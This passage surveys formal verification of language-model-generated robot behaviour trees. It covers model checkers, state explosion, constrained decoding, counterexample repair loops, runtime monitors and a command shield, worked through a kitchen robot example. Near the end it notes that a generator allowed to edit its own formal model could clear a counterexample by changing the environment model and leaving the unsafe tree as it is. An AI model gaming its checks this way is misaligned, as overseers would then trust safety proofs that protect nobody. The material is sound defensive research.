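| Nodes | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, one step per node | LTL, one step per tick | LTL, one step per node |
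|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | timeout |
| 519 | 0.24 s | timeout | 13.62 s | timeout |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | timeout | 153.65 s | timeout |

The step-by-step encoding timed out on trees with 519 or more nodes for CTL and 263 or more for LTL. At 263 nodes, its model had about 2²²⁶ possible states because it has to record the current node and the status of every leaf. The merged encoding had about 2¹⁰ possible states at the same size.

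These results show that a large tree need not be hard to verify, but they are less informative about realistic trees. The test trees had only two variables, a counter and a Boolean, so even the model with 2,055 nodes had 8,200 possible states. A generated kitchen tree might have only 30 nodes but far more states, because it needs variables for people, objects and the battery.

CTL is useful for the kitchen because it can express that success always remains possible. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that chooses its direction at random. The drone might fly north and south forever, so it is not guaranteed to reach the goal, but it can always still reach it. In CTL, this second property is AG EF goal, where AG means "in every reachable state" and EF means "eventually, in some possible future".

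For the kitchen, AG EF placed means that the robot never reaches a state from which it can't deliver the pan. This formula catches gates that block the task permanently, without assuming that people eventually move away. But it requires only one successful future from each state, however unlikely, so the formula can be wrongly satisfied if the environment model allows too many possibilities. The advice to allow any uncertain behaviour in the model therefore doesn't apply to this kind of property.

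### Verifying the drone trees

The battery flaw in the published drone tree was the same kind of error as the one in the kitchen tree with memory. Serbinowska and colleagues checked an invariant that requires the landing action to be active at every tick when the battery is critical. BehaVerify can draw a counterexample as one picture per tick, showing each node's status. In the tick that violates the invariant, the landing action has the status "invalid", which means it didn't run. A picture of the kitchen counterexample would show PersonClear as invalid while DriveToTable is running.

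They also rewrote the tree in a reactive style and moved its memory into blackboard variables. This reduced the number of reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000, and the time to check that the drone stays within its height limits from 86.87 s to 0.48 s. A tree with less hidden memory can therefore be much easier to verify.

BT2Fiacre, the tool for which Ingrand had written the original tree, did not finish the height check on either version within five minutes. Serbinowska and colleagues describe BehaVerify as several orders of magnitude faster. The timeout shows that it was at least 600 times faster on the rewritten tree, but only that it was at least about 3.5 times faster on the original. The two tools also give some nodes different meanings, so the comparison didn't use identical trees.

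In the other drone example, the neural network with 99.95% accuracy avoided every obstacle but could stop short of the goal. A neural network usually makes verification difficult because it involves many real-valued calculations. Serbinowska and colleagues avoided this problem by running the network on all 10,000 combinations of drone and goal positions and storing its outputs in a table. The model checker used the table, so its results were exact for that network.

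The safety check took less than a second for either network. The goal-reaching check took 9.24 s for the fully accurate network and 33.15 s for the other, which was 99.95% accurate. If the training data covered all 10,000 combinations, that accuracy would mean about five wrong answers, and the network would look almost perfect when tested on individual positions. But a single wrong answer can stop the drone for ever if it is a command to stay in place. This error shows up only when the verifier follows the network and the drone together from tick to tick.

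The table's size depends on the number of possible inputs, whatever the size of the network. A network that chose the kitchen robot's speed from four distance bands and three current speeds would need only 12 rows. But a network that detects people in camera images can't be stored this way, since even a 10 × 10 black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. BehaVerify can also describe a network's calculations as formulas, but these experiments didn't test that option.

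### Other methods of verification

Several other methods can check behaviour trees, but they cover different properties and make different assumptions.

| Method | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Biggar and Zamani's framework (2020) | LTL properties of the tree | Boolean variables only |
| Proof in Event-B | invariants, including for unbounded numbers | no memory, parallel nodes or decorators |
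| Translation to Fiacre | temporal properties, including time limits | large models may take too long |
| MoVe4BT | LTL properties of node statuses, including time limits | formulas can't refer to variables |
| Planning-based testing | that one node always runs before another that depends on it | one dependency at a time |

Biggar and Zamani translate the tree itself into LTL and check the result against an LTL specification. This method would be enough for the kitchen invariant, since *near* and *moving* are both Boolean. But Serbinowska and colleagues report that the method's published examples seemed to take over an hour even for very small trees, and Ingrand notes that it's unclear whether the translation could be automated.

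*Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (Tadiello and Troubitsyna, 2022) proves invariants without listing the states. Event-B describes a system as a set of events, each with conditions under which it can occur and variables it changes. To prove an invariant, an engineer shows that it holds at the start and that every event preserves it. The paper defines the general rules for nodes and trees once, so the engineer only has to add a new tree's structure, conditions and the effects of its actions.

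Their example is a robot that starts 10 m from a wall and moves 1 m closer at a time, as long as it is at least 5 m away. The invariant requires it to stay at least 3 m from the wall. The last permitted move takes the robot from 5 m to 4 m, so the invariant holds. But the move on its own doesn't preserve the invariant, because a robot at 3 m would end up at 2 m, so the proof also has to show that the tree allows a move only after the distance check has succeeded.

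This model resets every node before each tick, so all its sequences are reactive. If an engineer used it for the kitchen tree with memory, it would recheck PersonClear at every tick and miss the counterexample. In the wall example, the action also finishes instantly and never fails, and only the robot moves.

Ingrand translates each node into a small state machine in Fiacre, a formal language for systems with timing, and combines these state machines. The translation distinguishes `Sequence` from `ReactiveSequence`, so it can represent the kitchen error. It also generates some checks automatically, such as whether each node can succeed, fail or be halted. These checks are useful for generated trees because they can reveal a recovery branch that never runs.

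By default, a condition in Ingrand's verification model can return either success or failure, regardless of the rest of the model, so the engineer has to add a variable for *near* and link PersonClear to it. Without that link, model checking can prove that DriveToTable never runs after a failed check, but not that the robot never drives near a person.

Ingrand also tested a published tree for a Mars rover, which must not have its solar panels unfolded during a storm. The tool built a model of about 20,000 states in half a second and found a run that breaks the rule. Serbinowska and colleagues used BehaVerify to check a related rule, that the rover hibernates whenever there is a storm, and found that a low battery can prevent this. A third tool, BT2BIP, gave the same result. This agreement between independent translations is some evidence that the error is in the tree rather than in one of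 the tools.

MoVe4BT can model nodes that really run in parallel, which BehaVerify can't. But its formulas can refer only to node statuses, so an engineer who wants to use a condition such as near ∧ moving has to add a node that checks it. Serbinowska and colleagues found that adding a node can change the meaning of a formula. They wanted to verify that a variable eventually reaches a value and keeps it, but in MoVe4BT they could verify only that it reaches the value, because the added node isn't active at every step.

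In tests by BehaVerify's developers, MoVe4BT timed out at 250 nodes, while BehaVerify verified a tree with 20,000 nodes in 32 s. The developers believe MoVe4BT moves from leaf to leaf, which would take almost 200 million steps in the larger tree. Because they chose and ran the tests, the results may understate MoVe4BT's performance.

In *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues use a planner to search for errors. Some nodes depend on data from another node, as DriveToTable may need the table's position from a LocateTable skill. The planner's goal is to reach DriveToTable without that position, so any plan it finds is a run that violates the dependency. The method can also check order by treating "A must run before B" as if A produced data that B needs.

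Before the search, the method replaces every branch that doesn't contain a relevant node with a single leaf that can succeed or fail. This let it check random trees with up to 3,463 nodes, almost always in under a second. Köckemann and colleagues also tested trees from Magazino, a German company that makes warehouse robots. They found minor problems with missing data in trees that several hundred robots used every day. They report that such errors can go unnoticed for weeks, because they often occur in branches that run only after an unusual failure.

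This method would accept the kitchen tree with memory. PersonClear runs before DriveToTable, which satisfies the dependency, and the method cannot require the condition to stay true while the robot drives. It is therefore better suited to quickly rejecting trees with missing steps than to proving the kitchen invariant.

### State explosion

Each new variable multiplies the number of possible states, which is known as state explosion. Suppose the kitchen model records the distance to the nearest person from 0 to 500 cm, the robot's speed from 0 to 50 cm/s and the battery level from 0 to 100%. With three possible values each for the position of the pan, the position of the robot and the child at which the sequence resumes, there are

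501 × 51 × 101 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 70 million states.

If the model uses four distance bands, three speeds and three battery levels instead, there are only 972 states. The bands need boundaries at the distances used in the gate and the constraint. The model also has to allow every change that can happen in one tick. If a person can cross two bands between ticks but the model allows only one, the proof leaves out a dangerous run.

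The encoding affects how quickly verification time grows as the ranges of the variables widen. In 2022, Serbinowska and colleagues verified a tree for an underwater robot with three sets of variable ranges. When the model moved from leaf to leaf, the time to check a property about the robot's obstacle warning rose from 0.54 s with the smallest ranges to 323 s with the largest. When each step of the model covered a whole tick, the time in their best version rose only from 0.17 s to 1.10 s.

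A tool's limitations can also make a model larger. MoVe4BT can't give a variable a random value in one step, so Serbinowska and colleagues had to add a series of nodes to do it. When they gave BehaVerify the modified tree, the number of possible states rose from 2²³ to 2⁸⁰, although the number of reachable states hardly changed. BehaVerify still completed the check, because its model checker can represent large sets of states as compact diagrams without listing each state. But the size of such a diagram is hard to predict, and a small change to a model can make a check much slower.

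Some model checkers can also handle variables without fixed ranges. nuXmv, which BehaVerify uses, can check invariants and LTL formulas for such models, but not CTL formulas. Another option is to remove parts of the tree that can't affect the property, as the planning method does.

A check that runs out of time produces neither a proof nor a counterexample. A system that generates trees automatically has to treat a timeout as a rejection, or at least ask an engineer to simplify the model. Otherwise, a tree too complex to check could be accepted without verification.

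### When the robot runs a different tree

A proof applies to each node as the formal model defines it, but libraries differ on whether a plain `Sequence` has memory and on when a node with memory loses its saved position. Serbinowska and colleagues found that in PyTrees, this happens if a node above it succeeds or fails. In Colledanchise and Ögren's book, the node keeps its position until it finishes.

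Suppose a reactive sequence checks the battery before it ticks the three kitchen skills, and the battery check fails briefly while the robot is carrying the pan. Under the book's definition, the robot continues to the table once the battery check succeeds again. In PyTrees, the sequence starts again at PickPan, although the gripper already holds the pan. If an engineer verifies the tree under one definition and runs it under the other, the proof does not cover what the robot will do next.

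Parallel nodes have at least three definitions. Suppose a parallel node runs DriveToTable and WatchCamera, and requires one of them to succeed. WatchCamera returns "running" while the camera works and "failure" if it breaks. In PyTrees, one failure makes the whole node fail, so the robot stops. Under another common definition, the node fails only when it can no longer reach the required number of successes. DriveToTable might still succeed, so the robot keeps driving without a working camera.

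Engineers can reduce the risk of a mismatch by using one file for both verification and execution. BehaVerify can generate a PyTrees program from the file it verifies, although a developer still has to connect the skills to the robot. It can't yet generate trees for BehaviorTree.CPP, so someone would have to translate the kitchen tree between the two formats. BehaVerify also generates a Haskell version, which its developers use to check that the Python program and the verified model behave the same way.

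Ingrand's system also runs the formal model itself on the robot, with real skills in place of the simulated ones. If the verification model includes everything the running version can do, a proof that the model never reaches a dangerous state also applies to the robot. A counterexample doesn't prove that the robot can reach a dangerous state, because it may depend on a skill result that never occurs in practice.

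If the robot has to use another library, an engineer can at least test the translated tree in that library. For the kitchen gate, the engineer replaces the skills with simple test versions and runs the four cases from the hand check. In the last case, a person is near and DriveToTable was running at the previous tick. If the library ticks DriveToTable again, the exported file contains the wrong kind of sequence.

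## Using the verifier to correct the language model

An engineer who receives a counterexample can correct the tree by hand, or a program can send the counterexample back to the language model for repair. Formal checks can also influence the model earlier, while it is writing the tree or during its training. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on lists of actions and short programs. A few systems from 2026 use repair loops on behaviour trees, but no published system appears to steer a model with temporal logic while it writes a tree, or to train a model on trees that a model checker has verified.

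### Blocking violations as the model writes

Grammar-constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a file's syntax. Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, block actions that would violate an LTL formula.

Their system first translates the user's command into LTL. A language model paraphrases the command 20 times and writes ten formulas for each paraphrase, and a program picks a formula from the largest group of equivalent ones. This vote raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for robot arm commands.

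The program then converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, and a second language model, the planner, writes the plan one action at a time. Each action moves the automaton to a new state. If no path leads from that state to an accepting state, the decoder excludes the action and rescales the other probabilities, as a grammar-constrained decoder does with illegal tokens. In the kitchen example, the decoder would block DriveToTable until the plan contained TurnOffHob.

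The plans are lists of actions, such as "Goto yellow_room". Wu and colleagues tested SELP in simulation on 500 drone tasks and 500 tasks for an arm that sorts blocks, with one to five constraints each. The safety chip in the table is an earlier repair method.

| Planner | Safe plans, drone | Safe plans, arm | Planning time, drone | Planning time, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with three examples | 37.6% | 30.8% | 2.2 s | 4.1 s |
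| Safety chip | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s | 52.3 s |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 69.6% | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s | 7.6 s |

Even with the decoder on, 4.8% of drone plans were unsafe. Mistranslated formulas probably explain less than half of these, since only 2.0% of drone translations were wrong. Wu and colleagues don't break down the rest, but they count a timeout as a failure.

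Removing actions one at a time can also steer the model into an awkward plan, because the decoder ignores how likely the model is to complete a good plan after each remaining action. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the model's probability for each next token by an estimate of the probability that the finished plan will satisfy every constraint. Suppose the model gives PickPan a probability of 0.7 as the first action and TurnOffHob 0.3. A one-armed robot can't turn off the hob while it holds the pan, so perhaps 10% of the plans that start with PickPan satisfy the hob rule, compared with 90% of those that start with TurnOffHob. The products are 0.07 and 0.27, so TurnOffHob has a probability of 0.79 once the two are rescaled to sum to 1.

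Meta-Ctrl also tracks objects, so it can require the robot to open a dishwasher before putting a plate in. A single automaton for both the spelling and the order of actions would have needed 107 TB of memory for a typical task. Splitting it in two reduced this to 1.6 GB. On 100 household tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote one plan that ran to the end and none that completed its task. Enforcing syntax alone changed neither figure. With Meta-Ctrl, all 100 plans ran to the end and 47 completed the task, so a plan can satisfy all its preconditions and still not do what the user wanted.

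*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) also uses an automaton to exclude violations of temporal logic, but it was tested on text and sequences of images. Sathi and Tiwari report that earlier behaviour tree generators treat the task as unconstrained text synthesis.

The method doesn't transfer easily to trees. An automaton can check a list of actions from left to right because the robot will carry them out in that order, but the text of a tree doesn't directly show what the robot will do. For example, PersonClear comes before DriveToTable in the file under both kinds of sequence, but the tag around them determines whether the robot checks again while driving. A decoder for trees would have to consider every run of every tree that the unfinished file could still become.

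### Explaining a violation and asking again

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that blocks actions that violate constraints and explains the violations to the planner. A person writes the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL and an expert checks the formulas. A program joins the formulas with "and" and builds an automaton from the result. The planner, also GPT-4, then proposes one action at a time. If an action would violate the combined formula, the program rejects it and gives GPT-4 the constraints, the rejected action and the facts that the action would have changed. GPT-4 writes a short explanation, which the program adds to the planner's prompt before asking for another action. Without the explanation, the planner would probably propose something similar again, because its prompt would be unchanged.

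In one example, the planner proposes to walk to the bathroom, but the robot has to enter the living room first. The planner's corrected action violates a second constraint, that the robot must enter the bedroom before the living room. The third proposal is acceptable. The program also checks the decision to finish, so a plan can't end before the robot has met all its obligations.

On 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each, the planner violated no constraints and completed 98% of tasks when experts had checked the formulas. With unchecked formulas, 94% of its runs were safe on these tasks and 84% were safe in a simpler test about the order of visiting rooms. When the planner received the constraints only as English sentences, 56% of runs were safe in each test. On a Spot robot with up to ten constraints, the safety chip again prevented every violation, while 34% of runs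 were safe with English constraints. The chip also stopped the robot in three tests where the constraints contradicted the task.

The perfect scores are less surprising than they look, because the same formulas defined safety and controlled the robot. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the system always had the correct locations of the robot and objects.

The content of the feedback affects how well the model corrects its answers. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compared four feedback conditions on questions about the actions that software requirements demand of a machine. The model's final answers were right in 98.5% of cases when it received the violated requirement and a counterexample, 80.0% when it received the requirement alone, 58.5% when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and 55.4% when it received no feedback. Its first answers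 were about equally good in all four conditions, so the difference came from the repairs.

### Rewriting the prompt

A system can also repair the prompt instead of the plan. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o write driving plans as small programs for the model checker NuSMV. Each program chooses an action based on what the robot observes. A plan's loss is the fraction of rules it violates, so a plan that violates three of 15 rules has a loss of 0.2. One language model turns this result into written criticism, and another uses the criticism to rewrite the prompt. The cycle runs ten times, with 20 sample plans each time.

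The improved prompt produced plans that satisfied 86% of rules on test tasks, compared with 80% for a prompt containing hand-written examples. Using both gave 95%. The paper describes a set of 15 rules, but a comparison also gives 86% as the result for three rules and 71% for ten.

An average like this doesn't show which rules a plan breaks. A kitchen tree that satisfied 14 of the 15 rules but let the robot drive into people would score 93%. The score also depends on how strict each rule is, and it counts strict and lenient rules equally. One rule requires the robot to stop eventually after it sees a pedestrian, which it could do after hitting them, while another forbids driving forward whenever a pedestrian is present.

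### Training on verified plans

The number of satisfied rules can also serve as a reward in training. Yang and colleagues compare LAD-VF with RLVF, an earlier method that ranks plans by how many rules they satisfy and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. RLVF scored 97.8%, better than any of the prompts, but needed more than twice as many samples. The improvement also transferred less well. On physical robots, the fine-tuned model scored 90% for outdoor driving, 63% for an indoor delivery and 75% for a robot arm, compared with 90%, 88% and 85% for the rewritten prompt.

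*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test, in which only robot programs that satisfy every rule become examples for further training. GPT-4o-mini writes several programs for each task. A converter turns each program into an automaton, and a model checker tests the automaton against the rules in an environment where any observation can change at any step.

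One rejected program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove off without checking again, so it could miss a second pedestrian. The kitchen tree with memory had the same error. After fine-tuning on 100 verified examples, the model satisfied three driving rules nearly every time, an improvement of over 50%. On two other robots, the average improvement was 30%. On the driving tasks, one good example in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is mainly useful when nobody can supply an example.

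More recent work, such as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), takes its training reward from a planning program that tests whether a plan can run. It also produces symbolic plans rather than behaviour trees.

### Repair loops that use behaviour trees

In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 fills in a behaviour tree template with logical formulas that state, for example, when a subtask is complete. The solver Z3 checks the formulas against a model of the environment. If a check fails, GPT-5 receives the faulty formula, a description of the failure and, for most checks, a counterexample. The researchers generated and corrected five trees this way. The trees calculate rewards and restrict actions while another system learns to do the task; they don't control a robot themselves. The checks cover only runs of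 a fixed length.

*BTGenBot-2* (2026) repairs behaviour trees that control robots. With one example in the prompt, two validators raised its task success rate from 92.38% to 98.07%. But completing a task doesn't show that a tree satisfies a safety formula on every run.

*Behavior Tree Generation with LLM-MCTS-BT as a Pre-Planner Bridging Priors and Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches through revisions of a tree and has a language model rate each one from −2 to 2 on criteria that include safety. The system's trees completed 82.5% of 40 household tasks when it had full information about the environment. But the safety rating is only a language model's judgement, and the language model that Zhan and colleagues tested as a judge missed most unsafe runs.

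### Repairing the kitchen tree

Suppose the generator writes this draft, in which the sequence has memory:

Sequence(TurnOffHob, PickPan, PersonClear, DriveToTable, PlacePan)

An engineer has fixed four requirements: the base never moves while a person is near, the hob is off before the robot leaves, the gripper opens only at the hob or the table, and delivery always remains possible. For this example, skills may take any number of ticks but don't fail, the base stops within a tick, and the robot gives up if the whole tree returns failure.

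The model checker finds the two-tick violation, and the program sends it to the generator with the draft and all four requirements:

| Tick | Person | PersonClear | DriveToTable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not near | success | running | the base moves |
| 2 | near | not ticked | running | the base moves near a person |

The second row shows the effect of the error and also its cause, which is that PersonClear receives no tick. The generator then replaces the two middle nodes with ReactiveSequence(PersonClear, DriveToTable). This fixes the distance violation, but when someone comes close, PersonClear fails, the whole tree fails, and the robot stops the task with the pan still in its gripper.

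The program returns that run too. The generator now adds Brake, a skill that stops the base and then returns success:

ReactiveFallback(ReactiveSequence(PersonClear, DriveToTable), Brake)

The base still never moves near a person, but when Brake succeeds, the outer sequence can go on to PlacePan before the robot reaches the table. The second repair therefore breaks a requirement that the original draft satisfied.

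The third repair uses Stop, which returns running instead:

```
Sequence(
  TurnOffHob,
  PickPan,
  ReactiveSequence(
    ReactiveFallback(PersonClear, Stop),
    DriveToTable),
  PlacePan)
```

| Version | Distance | Hob | Gripper | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| First repair | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Second repair | satisfied | satisfied | violated | violated |
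| Third repair | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

If the program had re-checked only the distance rule, it would have accepted the first repair. Checking only the part of the tree that changed is also risky. Yang and colleagues' work on joint verification gives a theorem that verified plans stay safe when the robot runs them one after another, if the step from one to the next causes no violation. The theorem holds for rules about single moments, but not for every rule about what the robot has already done. For example, a rule might allow the robot to cross the hallway only once. Two plans that each cross it once are safe separately, and joining them in the kitchen causes no violation at the join, but the combined plan crosses the hallway twice.

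### When two agents misread the same instruction

A repair loop needs a correct formula. In *As You Wish*, a paper for the 2026 ICRA robotics conference, Zuzuárregui and Carpin describe a system that plans missions for farm robots. One language-model agent writes the mission and another writes the formula.

Both agents use Claude Sonnet 4 and read the user's instruction separately. The first writes a behaviour tree in XML, and the second writes an LTL formula. To keep them independent, the system compares only the number of tasks each found. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the instruction. If they don't, the second agent rewrites the formula. If they do, the model checker SPIN tests the behaviour tree against the formula and returns any violation to the first agent. The agents share ten retries per mission.

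Zuzuárregui and Carpin tested their system on 14 instructions, running each five times. It produced a verified mission that matched the user's intent in 63 of the 70 attempts, including all 20 attempts at instructions from farmers. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved 10 of them.

If both agents misread the instruction in the same way, the mission satisfies the formula and SPIN reports no error. Suppose both take "don't drive while anyone is close" to mean "don't set off". The first agent writes the kitchen tree with memory, the second writes G (start → ¬near), and the proof succeeds. GPT-5 may also miss the mistake, because the sample runs contain only the facts in the formula, and whether the base is moving isn't one of them.

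Two copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, just as repeated translations by one model do, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A shared mistake may have caused one failure in the results. One instruction failed in three of its five attempts, but the system recorded only two conflicts. In the other failed attempt, either the agents never agreed on the number of tasks, or all the checks accepted a mission that the user didn't want.

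Both agents can also overlook the same fact. One farmer asked for a row of seeds 300 feet long in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. Both agents had the field's dimensions, but the mission would have taken the robot outside the field. What appears to be the same instruction was counted as successful in all five attempts. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

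For the kitchen robot, an engineer would write the distance rule once and store it where neither agent can access it. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a program that checks the generated formula against such rules. It tests whether every run that satisfies the formula also satisfies the rules, and returns a counterexample if not. Here the counterexample would be a run in which someone walks up after the robot has set off. The farm system couldn't state the distance rule because it uses a restricted form of LTL without "always".

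### When the loop stops and how long it takes

The loop should stop when a tree satisfies every requirement or when it reaches a fixed limit. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two conditions for planning files. If the loop reaches the limit first, the robot has to refuse the task or ask for help, because the last draft still fails at least one requirement.

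A loop can also repeat itself if the generator is given only the latest counterexample, because it may return to a tree that failed two attempts earlier. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) avoids this by keeping every earlier attempt and its failure in the prompt. Zuzuárregui and Carpin had a related problem when both agents changed their answers at once and kept failing to agree, so now only one agent revises at a time.

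Sometimes no tree can satisfy the requirements, for example if someone always sits too close to the only free place at the table. More attempts won't help, but repeated failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible. A synthesis algorithm can prove that it is impossible for a small model, and the engineer would then know to change the requirements or the skills.

Writing the trees takes more time than checking them. The model that Adami and colleagues trained takes about a minute per tree, so the three kitchen repairs would add about three minutes, while a model checker can often check a small tree in seconds. The robot should therefore finish the repair loop before it picks up the pan. Fine-tuning and prompt optimisation take longer, but they happen in advance and save time if they reduce the number of repairs.

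### Why the guarantee comes from the final check

Training and feedback make a safe tree more likely, but they don't prove that any particular tree is safe. If a generator wrote safe trees 98% of the time and a household used 50 new trees a day, then without a final check the robot would run one unsafe tree a day on average. If the robot runs only trees that pass the final check, every tree it runs satisfies the formulas in the model of the kitchen, however poor the generator is, though a better generator needs fewer attempts to produce a tree that passes.

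Constrained decoding comes closer to a guarantee because it rules out violations rather than making them less likely. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that blocking tokens only controls what the decoder can produce, and doesn't ensure that the resulting program finishes or does the right thing. The generated tree's executions therefore still need to be checked.

The generator must also not be able to change what the check tests. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reviews a system in which a language model writes both a program and its formal model, and may correct either after a counterexample. In the kitchen, a generator with that freedom could remove the counterexample by changing the environment model instead of the tree.

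## What a proof about the tree assumes, and how the assumptions are guarded at run time

A proof about the kitchen tree holds in a model of the kitchen, so it protects people only as far as the real kitchen matches the model. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a simplified model can leave out. Robot agents attempted 39 household tasks in a text version, where stored records determine what the robot can see and reach, and again in a physics simulator, where the robot has to move and interpret camera images. Of 293 runs that succeeded in text, 168 (57%) also succeeded in the simulator. Some agents made different decisions the second time, but errors in perception and movement also changed the results.

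### Five assumptions

The kitchen proof depends on five assumptions. If any of them fails, the proof remains logically valid, but the robot can still hurt someone.

The proof assumes that every condition returns the correct result. PersonClear, for example, reads a blackboard variable that the camera software updates. If that software crashes while nobody is near, the variable keeps its last value. PersonClear then succeeds at every tick, and the robot can hit the next person who walks in.

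The proof assumes that skills behave as modelled. Suppose DriveToTable returns success 30 cm short of the table. The tree then runs PlacePan, and the gripper opens over the floor, even though in the model it opens only at the hob or the table. Hübel and colleagues injected faults like this into their text version, including navigation that stopped short of its target and false reports of arrival.

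The proof assumes that ticks arrive on time. If one condition node waits half a second for a slow image model, the whole tree waits. The robot and a person can get about a metre closer in that time, but time in the LTL formula is measured only in ticks, so the delay doesn't violate it.

*The environment stays within its model.* The earlier gate distance of 1.635 m allowed for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, but a child running at the robot at 3 m/s can reach the pan before the robot stops.

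*Nothing drives the motors except through the tree.* Many robots have a built-in charging routine. If it starts when the battery runs low, the robot may drive to the charger with the hot pan, past anyone in the way, even though the tree is running no driving skill.

Some of these failures have simple safeguards. PersonClear can be written to return failure whenever its latest reading is more than, say, 0.2 s old. The motor controller can stop the base if no new command arrives within a similar time, which also protects against a crash of the tree itself. Engineers can also route all speed commands, including those from the charging routine, through one program that checks them.

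### When the sensor misses a person

A sensor that is working normally also makes mistakes. Suppose it misses a person in one reading out of a thousand, and someone stays in its view for 600 ticks, which is one minute at ten ticks a second. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

One missed reading does not necessarily cause harm. If the person is 3 m away, the gate would have been open anyway. If the robot is waiting beside someone, a false "clear" lets it accelerate for a tenth of a second. At 1 m/s², it moves 0.5 cm before the next reading and another 0.5 cm while it brakes, so it violates the kitchen constraint but travels only 1 cm.

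A miss matters more when someone crosses the gate's threshold while the robot is driving at full speed. Braking then starts one tick late, and the gap shrinks by a further 0.21 m. Engineers can allow for one such miss by adding 0.21 m to the trigger distance.

If errors were independent, the chance of two misses in a row during that minute would be only about 0.06%. But the cause of one miss is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Steam may hide the person, sunlight may dazzle the camera, or the person may be wearing a dark coat in front of a dark cupboard.

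Suppose the sensor still misses one reading in a thousand overall, but after each miss it has a 90% chance of missing the next reading too. The misses then come in clusters, and the chance of at least one miss in the minute falls to about 6%. However, a cluster lasts ten readings on average, which is one second, and in that time the gap can shrink by 2.1 m, more than the trigger distance. To set the margin, the engineer therefore needs to know how long the sensor can go on missing someone, as well as its average error rate.

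Another sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the existing one. Two cameras side by side may both miss a person behind the same cloud of steam. PersonClear can also require several clear readings in a row before it reopens the gate, so that a single missed detection can't restart a waiting robot. This doesn't protect a person the sensor has never detected.

### Monitors inside the tree

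A runtime monitor checks a formula while the robot is working. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how to generate monitors from LTL formulas and connect them to the tree so that the tree can respond to a violation.

A program first converts the formula into a Büchi automaton. The automaton may have several possible next states, so the monitor keeps a set of all the states the automaton could be in and updates it at each step. If the set becomes empty, no later event can make the formula true, and the monitor reports a violation. If the set contains an accepting state in which the automaton can always remain, the formula is certain to hold. Otherwise, the result is still unknown.

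For the rule "turn off the hob before leaving", the monitor's result is "unknown" while the robot stands at a lit hob. It becomes "satisfied" once the hob is off, or "violated" if the robot leaves first. For the rule "the pan eventually reaches the table", the monitor can never report a violation, because the pan might still arrive.

A monitor for the kitchen constraint would report a violation only once the robot was moving near someone. To prevent the violation, the monitored formula has to describe what the robot is about to do. Serbinowska and colleagues show this with a simulated drone on a grid. They had verified its controller for moves of one square but wanted it to fly faster, at two squares per move. One monitor checks whether the planned move would end on an obstacle, and another checks whether the drone is about to turn straight back, which could trap it in a loop. If either reports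 a violation, the tree shortens the move to one square.

They then translated the monitors into the input language of BehaVerify and checked the tree and its monitors as a single model. The drone never hit an obstacle with the obstacle monitor in place, but without it the model checker returned a run that ended in a crash. Checking that the drone always reaches its goal was much harder. It took about 25 minutes on the easiest grid, 9 squares by 9, and they didn't complete it on any other.

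Verifying the monitor with the tree can also reveal that a response comes too late. When Serbinowska and colleagues used Copilot, a NASA tool, to generate the same monitors, its monitor for turning back reported each violation one step late, a delay described in Copilot's documentation. In the kitchen, a one-tick delay would add another 0.21 m of travel.

A monitor can also check the assumptions of the proof. For example, it can measure how fast people approach and have the tree slow or stop the robot if anyone exceeds 1.6 m/s. The monitor needs suitable data. If it uses the same camera as PersonClear, neither will detect a person the camera misses.

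### A shield for a four-legged robot

A monitor leaves the response to the tree, whereas a shield changes the command itself. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in plain English. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into 17 bits that specify which feet touch the ground, the gait, the speed, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances.

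The engineers write rules in LTL about these values. One rule limits the speed to level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground, and another forbids galloping on steep slopes. Before the robot starts, a synthesis program solves a game like the one that produced the kitchen's winning set. In this game, the environment stays within stated limits and the shield chooses the final command. The program stores the winning strategy as a finite state machine whose state records the relevant history, so a rule can depend on earlier steps.

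At run time, the shield looks up the proposed command in this machine. If the command is safe, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, a function prepared in advance returns a command that satisfies the rules. For example, if someone says "gallop forward quickly" on slippery ground, the shield might substitute a slower trot. The language model isn't given the rules and can't change them.

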